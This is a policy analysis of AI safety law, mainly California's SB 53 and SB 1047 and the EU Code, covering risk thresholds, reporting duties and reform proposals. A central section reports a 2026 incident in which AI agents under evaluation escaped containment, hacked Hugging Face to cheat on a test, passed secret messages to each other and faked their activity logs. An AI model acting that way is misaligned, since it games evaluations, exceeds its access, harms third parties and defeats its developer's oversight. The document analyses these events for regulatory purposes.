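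SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no geographical limit, and Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025) interprets the act as covering foreign developers that make a frontier model publicly available to Californians. Under that interpretation, a Chinese company that published such a model would have the same duties as an American one. But California might find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the state.

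The EU's rules also apply wherever the developer is based. A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open source, so officials have someone to contact. The Commission's power to order a withdrawal is weaker against an open-weight model, because an order could stop official downloads in the EU but wouldn't remove copies people already have.

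## Which harms does the catastrophic list leave out?

SB 53 requires large developers to assess only catastrophic risks, so even a developer with the largest model in the world and billions in revenue has no duty under the act to look for most of the ways its model might hurt people. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and must come from a single incident that involves conduct on the act's list.

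New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, so legislators widened the test in this respect. But the casualty and damage thresholds are alternatives, so harms that fall short of each can't be added together to meet the test. A cyberattack that killed 45 people, injured no one else and did $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold.

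### Harms to individuals

Conversations with flattering chatbots have led some people to delusions and even self-harm, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025). SB 53's casualty threshold excludes this kind of harm because each conversation affects one person. The act's list of conduct doesn't include flattering a distressed user either, so the harm would still be excluded if it affected 60 people.

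Discrimination fits the definition even less well. A model could unfairly reject 100,000 job applicants without killing or injuring anyone or damaging any property. Privacy violations fit only slightly better. If a model carried out a cyberattack on a hospital group and exposed ten million medical records, the act would count the hospitals' property losses but probably not the patients' loss of privacy.

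### Many small losses

Some harms are large only when added together. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, describe "nudifying" applications, which use AI to make sexual images of real adults and children without their consent. Each image is a separate act with its own victim, so the images together don't count as a "single incident" under SB 53. They also don't meet the law's other criteria, because making such an image isn't on its list of conduct and doesn't damage property.

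Fraud shows the effect of the single-incident condition more clearly, because "theft by false pretense" is on the list. Suppose a criminal sets up an agent based on a frontier model and leaves it running. The agent finds people online, gains their trust and persuades each of them to send $5,000. After 500 days it has defrauded 300,000 people:

300,000 × $5,000 = $1.5 billion

The act defines property to include intangible property, so money in a bank account should count. The agent also works without meaningful human oversight, as the clause on theft requires. If the criminal chose the victims and approved the messages, the fraud would fall outside the clause, however much the victims lost.

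The act doesn't define "incident", so the number of incidents depends on how a court groups the thefts.

| What counts as one incident | Loss per incident | Share of the $1 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One victim | $5,000 | 0.0005% |
| One day | $3 million | 0.3% |
| Thirty days | $90 million | 9% |
| The whole campaign | $1.5 billion | 150% |

At least 200,001 of the thefts would have to count as a single incident to exceed $1 billion. The state could argue that they do, because one agent committed them all by the same method. The developer could reply that the agent deceived each victim separately, over more than a year. The developer's reading seems more natural, since the word "single" must exclude something and a long series of separate thefts is an obvious candidate. The developer also interprets the word first, when it decides which risks to assess.

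If the same agent broke into one bank and took $1.5 billion in an afternoon, the theft would clearly count. The loss would be the same, but a bank can probably absorb and investigate it better than 300,000 households can.

The fraud fits the EU's list more easily. The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes deceiving large populations under harmful manipulation, and it doesn't require a minimum loss or that the harm come from a single incident.

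### Persuasion and manipulation

The EU's four compulsory risks include harmful manipulation, but the list in California's SB 53 does not. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say that disinformation risks from DeepSeek's R1 are widely documented. R1 is too small for SB 53 to cover, but even if a much larger model had the same problem, its developer would not have to assess it, because the act's list of conduct doesn't include spreading disinformation.

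A model's false stories could also fall short of SB 53's severity threshold, even if they changed the result of an election, because they might kill nobody and damage no property. The act covers deception only in narrower circumstances, such as when a model uses it to steal or to get around its developer's controls, so deceiving millions of voters would not count by itself.

One reason for caution about adding persuasion to the list is that a legislature would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary argument, since advertisers, campaigners and teachers all try to change people's beliefs. The EU's definition relies on terms such as "strategic distortion", which leave developers and officials to decide much of what counts as manipulation.

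### Slow changes in society

The last group includes concentration of power and the gradual loss of human influence over decisions. If banks, hospitals and government departments come to depend on a few companies' models, those companies will gain a lot of influence over these institutions, and a fault in one model could affect many of them at once.

SB 53 could cover a sudden disaster caused by such a fault, if the disaster involved conduct on the list. But the single-incident condition excludes the growing dependence itself, which doesn't happen on any particular date. The clause on evading control doesn't cover it either, because a model hasn't evaded control if officials gradually let it make more of their decisions.

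The Code's definition of loss of control is somewhat broader, and might cover a country that couldn't switch off a model because its hospitals would stop working. Signatories must also consider concentration of power and risks to economic security and democratic processes, but they can then decide that these risks aren't systemic.

### What the exclusions remove

SB 53 also has three exclusions. The exclusion for harm caused in combination with other software removes little, because it applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and the definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution.

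The exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" removes more harms from the list. If a chemistry textbook in a public library explains how to make a toxic gas, a developer doesn't have to treat its model's ability to repeat that explanation as a catastrophic risk. Without this exclusion, developers would have to assess their models' knowledge of ordinary science.

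The exclusion shouldn't cover advice that nobody has published. If a user describes a failed experiment and the model works out what went wrong, the textbook doesn't contain a similar answer. The case is harder when a model combines facts from 40 public papers into one plan. No source contains the plan, so it probably isn't available in a substantially similar form, but a developer could argue that every fact in it is publicly available.

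The exclusion also ignores that a model can make information much easier to find and understand. Suppose 100 people a year would have found the textbook's explanation by themselves, and 10,000 get it from the model. A hundred times as many people could then misuse it, but the act treats the model as having added nothing.

This exclusion applies only to information. If a model uses a publicly known software weakness to carry out its own cyberattack, the harm comes from what the model does, so the developer still has to consider it.

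SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the armed forces used a frontier model in a lawful cyber operation, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to assess the danger of that operation. The exclusion doesn't cover state agencies, foreign governments or private companies. It probably doesn't cover a criminal who steals a model from a federal agency either, because the theft isn't a lawful activity of the government.

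California has little power over federal operations anyway, so the exclusion may not reduce its control much. The state does lose some information, because developers can omit these uses from their risk summaries. The exclusion also covers only "lawful" operations, and developers may know too little about a classified operation to judge whether it is legal.

### How the EU's list changed

The drafters of the EU's Code spent nine months on it and changed the list of risks with each draft. The first draft, published on November 14, 2024, listed six systemic risks, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Torchio and Goodger write that the division into two levels of risk began with the second draft, but Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, two of whom belonged to the working group, say the first draft already had it.

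The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five compulsory risks. The final Code keeps four of them under similar names, but not the fifth, "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The draft gave the example of companies that use a model in important automated decisions and illegally discriminate against large numbers of people. It listed privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent as "additional risks", which signatories had to consider when looking for other systemic risks.

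In March 2025, the third draft moved discrimination to this other list and made the list optional. Providers had to define risk tiers only for the four remaining compulsory risks. This mattered because the tiers had to include an unacceptable level, at which a provider might have to withhold its model.

Many groups objected. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), argued that the draft would let companies decide whether to assess risks to fundamental rights. Outside assessors wouldn't have corrected an omission, because the draft only required them to examine risks the company had already identified. A joint letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), made a similar complaint about rights and the protection of children, and the AI Act's lead negotiators objected in a separate letter.

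Some critics of the list did not want discrimination restored to it. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, said in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that it had been concerned about the compulsory risks since the first draft. It wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate problems than the state of the technology years from now.

The drafters responded by acknowledging that the optional risks were serious, but said they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They also relied on the act's condition that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which lets a provider leave out a bias that much weaker models share.

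The critics replied that the number of people a model affects should matter too. A biased model that screens applicants for 10,000 employers does far more harm than an equally biased one that screens for ten. The act's preamble also mentions bias and discrimination when it discusses systemic risk.

The drafters have the better reading of the definition. It mentions reach as one reason a risk might have a significant impact on the EU market, which is a further condition, so a risk that reaches many people must still be specific to advanced capabilities. However, the Center for Democracy & Technology cites research suggesting that some discrimination may meet the condition about capabilities. The research found that making language models larger can make them more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even as they understand the dialect better.

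The final Code, published in July 2025, was a partial retreat from the third draft.

| Risk | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Optional | Must be considered |
| Privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent | Must be considered | Optional | Must be considered |

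Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, said the final version of the code of practice contained important provisions on fundamental rights but also important concessions to model providers, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. That seems fair. The final version still singles out four systemic risks that every provider must assess, so Torchio and Goodger go too far when they write that it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

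The chairs of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* wanted to keep its duties narrow. In an accompanying statement, they suggested that the Commission could use its enforcement priorities to limit the duties to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". This would make it easier for providers to drop discrimination and privacy from their assessments.

### The case for a short list

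A longer list would mean more work for every developer covered by the law. The final Code has four compulsory risks and names about 12 other kinds to consider. It suggests that an evaluation should usually get at least 20 business days. If one team spent 20 days on each risk, the four compulsory risks would take 80 days and 16 risks would take 320, more than a working year. Several teams could work at once, and some tests would be much simpler than others, but specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks would still get less help and attention.

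An industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, warned that overly complex provisions would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefits. The drafters also said in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that its burdens should not be excessive relative to their aims. The argument is strongest if other laws deal with the harms left off the list. The drafters named four: the rest of the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

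These laws cover some of the first group, harms to individuals. Several European data protection authorities opened investigations into DeepSeek's app and R1, so the GDPR can be useful against a model's developer. The AI Act also requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, to check their data for bias. But the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that these companies only have to manage risks they can reduce through their own system's design or the information they provide. If the bias comes from a general model they bought, they may not be able to remove it, and these rules don't require the model's developer to do so.

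The Digital Services Act partly covers persuasion, because it requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks that include harm to fundamental rights. A platform might therefore have to deal with large numbers of false stories written by a model. The model's developer has this duty only if it also runs such a platform or search engine, so the act does less about manipulation in private chatbot conversations.

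The case for leaving out the other two groups is weaker. Fraud is already illegal, but the criminal in the example may be abroad, and each victim has lost too little to justify the cost of a long investigation. The Digital Markets Act regulates only the powerful technology companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and mainly their platforms. None of the four laws is designed to deal with people gradually losing influence over decisions they hand to AI.

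These are also European laws, so they do little for Californians. American law bans fraud and many kinds of discrimination, with or without AI. But those bans apply mainly to the person who commits the fraud or the employer who discriminates, and they don't require a model's developer to check for either risk before release.

The case for a short list, even where it's convincing, doesn't justify SB 53's single-incident condition. Theft by false pretense is already on the list, so counting the fraud victims together wouldn't add another kind of harm for developers to study.

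## What happened when the rules met real cases in 2026?

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when a serious case tested its definitions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. About 700 agents joined the attack, Mission Local reports. OpenAI, quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), said the agents were after secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

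Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and no public estimate of the damage comes anywhere near $1 billion. Under SB 53, the extent of the harm mattered more than anything the agents did.

### SB 53's four definitions

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In the text that AGORA reproduces, an event qualifies if it fits any one of four definitions.

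| Definition | What fits the attack | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Very little, since the agents attacked another company's servers | Any reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack by models that evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
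| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control | Any reported injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Apparent deception of the developer | Arguable |

The attack involved almost exactly the conduct described in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was too small to meet that definition. The act defines the risk as one of mass casualties or enormous damage, so the risk hasn't materialised until harm on that scale happens. A lawyer could argue that it "materialised" when the agents got loose, and that any harm they then did should count, however small, but that reading doesn't fit the definition.

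The clause on loss of control would have covered the attack without its last five words, "causing death or bodily injury". According to California Assembly staff, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. This clause and the one on parameters are the most likely to have been changed in this way.

The 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers doesn't help either, because the event still has to fit one of the four definitions.

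### Was it reportable as deception?

The attack seems to meet most of the deception clause's conditions. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer relies on those logs to see what its models are doing, so faking them looks like a deceptive technique against OpenAI's monitoring.

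The exception for evaluations is harder to apply. Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, which would exempt everything the agents did. But the act exempts only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

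The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents coordinated an intrusion that nobody had asked for, and OpenAI says it learned of this from the victim. If agents could do this to a technology company, a similar group might break into a hospital network or a payment system, where the harm could be far greater.

However, the agents were apparently trying to get help with a test, and lives don't depend on Hugging Face as they do on a hospital. An event can also reveal that a risk was already higher than people thought, without increasing it. The act doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase, which makes this condition hard to apply to an unreleased model.

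The state decided that the attack wasn't reportable. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In these remarks, neither official said which condition the attack didn't meet.

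The office's conclusion is defensible, but the deception clause makes it less obvious than those remarks suggest. Three months later, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a complaint against OpenAI that anything that depends on a computer or the internet could be in danger if the company lost control of its agents again. A complaint is one side's case, and Bonta wasn't applying SB 53's definition. Still, his allegation is hard to reconcile with the office's conclusion that the attack revealed no material increase in catastrophic risk.

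### What a report would have added

In this case the state didn't lose much by not getting a report. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That was probably sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. OpenAI also published much more than an SB 53 report has to include, which is only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

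OpenAI let outside investigators in by choice, though, and on its own terms. A company that wanted less attention could have refused. Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to records covering only 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem.

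The reporting duty matters most for incidents that a company hasn't announced. After OpenAI's disclosure, the public learned that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into outside organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

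Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack. But the form must include a question about why the event qualifies, and a victim would have to apply the same four definitions while knowing far less than OpenAI about what the agents had done.

### The same attack under SB 1047

SB 1047, which was vetoed, had a wider definition. In AGORA's copy of the bill, an "artificial intelligence safety incident" was one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four means. Two of the four describe the July attack well: a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

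The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, starting when it learned of the incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred. Under SB 53, the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both measures, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text mostly supports him, though he was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. The bill would have applied only if the tested models exceeded its compute and cost thresholds. That seems likely for a leading developer's newest models, but OpenAI hasn't published those figures.

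The remaining doubt is similar to the one about SB 53's deception clause, since the attack had to increase the risk of a much worse event. But SB 1047's version was easier to satisfy. It did not require deception, it had no exception for evaluations, and any demonstrable increase in risk was enough, even if it was not "material". The event could also be less severe than under SB 53, because $500 million in damage from an autonomous crime would have counted as a critical harm.

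The bill might not have prevented the attack. It banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk but exempted use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could have run the test unless the attorney general persuaded a court that the evaluation was unreasonable. The bill would also have required protections against misuse before training began, and yearly outside audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argues that such duties would have helped companies prevent losses of control. That's plausible, but an annual auditor could easily have missed a flaw in one test environment.

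### The EU, New York and Illinois

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. An intrusion by hundreds of agents into another company's servers seems to qualify easily. If it caused serious property damage, it would also fall under the category with a 15-day reporting deadline.

It is harder to tell whether the EU's duties applied to the models involved. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI was testing two models, one of which it had not released. The AI Act regulates providers that put models on the EU market, so OpenAI could argue that an experimental model isn't covered yet. The Commission could reply that the Code deals with risks throughout a model's development, and that the other model had already been released. The argument for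 reporting is therefore much stronger than under SB 53, but a company determined to resist could still dispute it.

New York's and Illinois' laws came too late to settle whether the July attack had to be reported. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Governor Pritzker had signed Illinois' only days before the attack. Both define catastrophic risk as California does, so a reporting category that depends on that definition would raise the same doubts about the attack. Their 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but it applies only to reportable events.

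### The attorney general's suit

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two OpenAI entities as defendants, along with 100 others whom the state may identify later.

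The complaint alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, and that for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta cites other attacks, including some on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

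OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar break-ins. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The count might include anything from an agent briefly ignoring an instruction to one breaking into a server.

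The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. The complaint's title page cites those two laws but not SB 53, and press accounts of the claims don't mention SB 53 either. SB 53 could still come into the case, because a plaintiff can use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other laws.

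Bonta's accusations resemble violations of two SB 53 provisions: the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the duty to follow a published framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its framework, breaking them would violate SB 53 even though the attack wasn't a reportable incident.

The older laws avoid some difficulties. Under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could defend them as reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no threshold for severity or compute. It also lets a court order a company to change its practices, while SB 53 provides only for civil penalties.

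The penalties themselves could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both OpenAI entities, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court might count differently, for example by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But the court order is probably the more valuable part of the suit.

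OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, CBS News reports. The company said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI was transparent, alleging in the complaint that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

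OpenAI's objection has some merit. The company became a target partly because its victim noticed the attack and OpenAI then published an account. A suit under general law depends on the attorney general finding out about a problem and choosing to act, so a developer that hides its incidents well may never face one. A reporting duty would at least apply equally to OpenAI's competitors. General law also gives a careful company little guidance, since the terms "unfair" and "nuisance" don't specify how securely it must isolate a test.

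### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had breached the safety commitments in its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

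Fortune wrote that a violation could expose the company to "millions of dollars in fines", but the maximum is $1 million per violation, so fines that large would take several violations. The Midas Project can't sue, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes. The state seems to have published no finding on the allegation by August. That month, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

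The allegation shows a strength of SB 53, which is that a developer violates the act by breaking its own framework, even if no harm results. An outsider could also compare what OpenAI had published about the model with what it had promised, which is how the act's transparency is supposed to work.

However, such a dispute depends on the company's own wording. If a framework is vague about when a safeguard must be in place, the developer can choose the reading that suits it, and the attorney general has to prove that reading wrong. It is also unclear whether the framework duty covered GPT-5.3-Codex. The duty applies only to a developer's frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated that even GPT-5 took less than that, and OpenAI hasn't published the total for GPT-5.3-Codex. If it was below the threshold, the release could have broken OpenAI's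 promises without violating California's law.

### The Commission's first requests

The European Commission made its first formal requests for information in August 2026. The Commission can ask a provider how it tests its models, or how it contains them during testing, simply to check that the provider is complying with the act. A request isn't an accusation, and the Commission can make one even if no one has reported an incident.

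The Commission's requests are similar to Bonta's subpoenas, but the Commission has a more direct remedy for a poor answer. Article 101 of the act allows it to fine a provider for ignoring a request or supplying incomplete or misleading information, without first proving that the provider's model was unsafe. Bonta complained that OpenAI had stonewalled him, and then had to sue over the company's underlying conduct. However, the requests alone are little evidence of how strictly the Commission will enforce the safety duties.

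### Which stage missed the attack?

In the Hugging Face case, the Office of Emergency Services' objection was about the incident, not SB 53's scope test. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, and the company treats itself as covered by the law. In theory, the two models under test might have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the office didn't suggest this.

If the legislature had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and abolished the revenue test, OpenAI's reporting duty would not have changed, and the attack would still not have met the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. If the legislature had instead kept the scope test and deleted the five words about death and injury from the clause on loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report the attack within 15 days.

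Legislators knew they had set this threshold high. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met it when the act passed. Singer and Phillips-Robins had warned in 2025 that such a high bar might leave governments with less information. By September, OpenAI itself had called for amendments, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Newsom had also asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

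The act's other duties may have worked better than its incident rule. OpenAI may have described the danger of agents escaping before July, in the summaries of internal risks that it has to send the state. The public can't check whether it did, because the act exempts those summaries from California's public records law. Summaries of possible risks also don't replace information about what actually went wrong.

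The state learned of the 80 losses of control only because Bonta was investigating one of them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Most losses of control like these won't appear in that summary unless companies volunteer more than SB 53 requires.

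## Which changes would close the gaps, and at what cost?

Some proposed changes would alter only a few words of SB 53, while others would need new agencies or a different kind of law. The proposals from California's leaders seem mostly to concern companies the act already covers. They would make those companies report more and let the state check their work and sometimes stop it. Changing the scope test would cover more of the models the act misses, but it would also burden companies that now have no duties under the act.

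### Reporting incidents that hurt nobody

To close the gap seen in the Hugging Face attack, legislators could delete the condition of death or injury from SB 53's clause on loss of control. The change would affect only frontier developers, and it would add little to their work because each report is short.

The state's costs might be higher. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing. If five companies each reported 80 a year, an official who spent half a day on each report would need 200 working days to read them all, and might overlook the few that mattered.

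Much therefore depends on the definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after that law passed, nobody has settled which incidents companies must report. California could reduce the problem by having companies report immediately when a model leaves its test environment or enters someone else's system without permission. Companies could count smaller lapses in the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send the state.

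In August 2026, OpenAI asked for a narrower change, which would extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). This would settle a doubt about when the act starts to apply. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a model halfway through its training isn't yet a frontier model.

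OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This fits the July attack well, but it may not cover an agent that escapes to a rented server and steals nothing, or one that fakes its logs inside the company. The passage Engadget quotes also mentions only monitoring, not reporting the findings to the state.

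In September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes by November 16. According to Jefferson Public Radio, he asked how to require AI companies to have outside evaluators, independent checks of their safety frameworks, a way to shut models down and wider incident reporting. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends making companies disclose more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

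A shorter deadline helps only once a company knows about an incident. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May but learned of the July attack from its victim, so a 48-hour deadline might not have brought the state a report much sooner. A shorter deadline could also give companies a reason to monitor less closely, because SB 53's deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI's monitoring duty would reduce that incentive, so it would be a useful addition to the state's proposal.

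### Lower severity figures and a longer list

Lowering the 50-death threshold would probably change developers' incident reports more than their risk assessments. A developer would run much the same tests of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon whether the threshold was 50 deaths or ten.

Lowering the damage threshold might not help much either. In the earlier example, an agent defrauded 300,000 people of $5,000 each. Even if the legislature cut the threshold from $1 billion to $100 million, the fraud would fall short if a court treated each victim as a separate incident or grouped the thefts into monthly incidents of $90 million each.

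Counting related thefts together would work better, but the legislature would have to define "related". If it only deleted the word "single", the law would also count thefts by unconnected criminals together. A popular model would reach $1 billion once agents run by different people had taken an average of $10 from each of 100 million victims. The law could avoid this by combining only acts by the same person or the same group of agents.

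SB 53's cyberattack clause seems to exclude attacks that a human directs. Deleting the condition about human oversight for cyberattacks would fix this. The change should add little work for companies that have signed the EU's Code, because they already assess how much their models help human attackers.

Covering more kinds of harm would be more burdensome. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has five risk domains. Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control are close to SB 53's list. The other two are harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Regulators could add domains but could not remove these five, because the statute would name them. This would prevent a regulator from dropping one to please the industry, but a domain that proved unimportant would keep taking up testers'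 time until Congress changed the law.

A proposed California ballot measure would require companies to submit safety plans that cover workforce displacement as well as safety and loss of human control, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). A safety plan seems a poor tool for dealing with job losses, because they depend on what thousands of employers do with the model, whereas a developer can test whether its model answers questions about viruses.

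The November report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job loss or harm to children's mental health, according to CalMatters. Its coauthors argue that once the state has accredited auditors for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to evaluate models for other harms. That is plausible for discrimination, which auditors can measure, but accreditation wouldn't require anyone to look for it.

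### State standards, auditors and shutdown orders

The report's other main proposals would strengthen the duties of covered developers. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, so a company could no longer satisfy the law by following a weak framework of its own. In the earlier example of two developers with different biological thresholds, the one with the laxer threshold would have to meet the state's minimum.

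California has two new laws on AI auditors. Senate Bill 813 sets up a system for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. A California Assembly analysis written before Newsom signed the bill describes a new state commission that would publish the standards. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. But as Jefferson Public Radio notes, neither law requires an AI company to use an auditor.

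The report proposes mandatory verification. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Turkish agency Anadolu, says licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or expertise.

Auditors who depend on AI companies for work may hesitate to fail them. A staff member of METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The report suggests officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. This would remove much of the pressure, but officials would need to know what each auditor was competent to test.

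There may also be too few auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks no healthy market for them exists yet, so its blueprint has the government do all the examinations at first. Private auditors could later check whether a company follows its framework, but only the government would ever judge whether the framework is good enough. That division makes sense, because deciding what is good enough in effect sets policy.

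Lack of staff could weaken even a mandatory test. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a federal proposal that would require a government centre to evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A busier centre would be more likely to miss its deadlines, so more models could be released before their evaluations were finished. California would face the same problem if it set a deadline that its auditors couldn't meet.

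The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, which CalMatters describes as a remedy for companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

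Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal, federal emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. This protects companies better than California's proposal, under which the developer would have to go to court, so a mistaken order might last longer. Such an order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model.

Neither version could switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Officials also can't stop an emergency they don't know about, so the shutdown power depends on the reporting rule.

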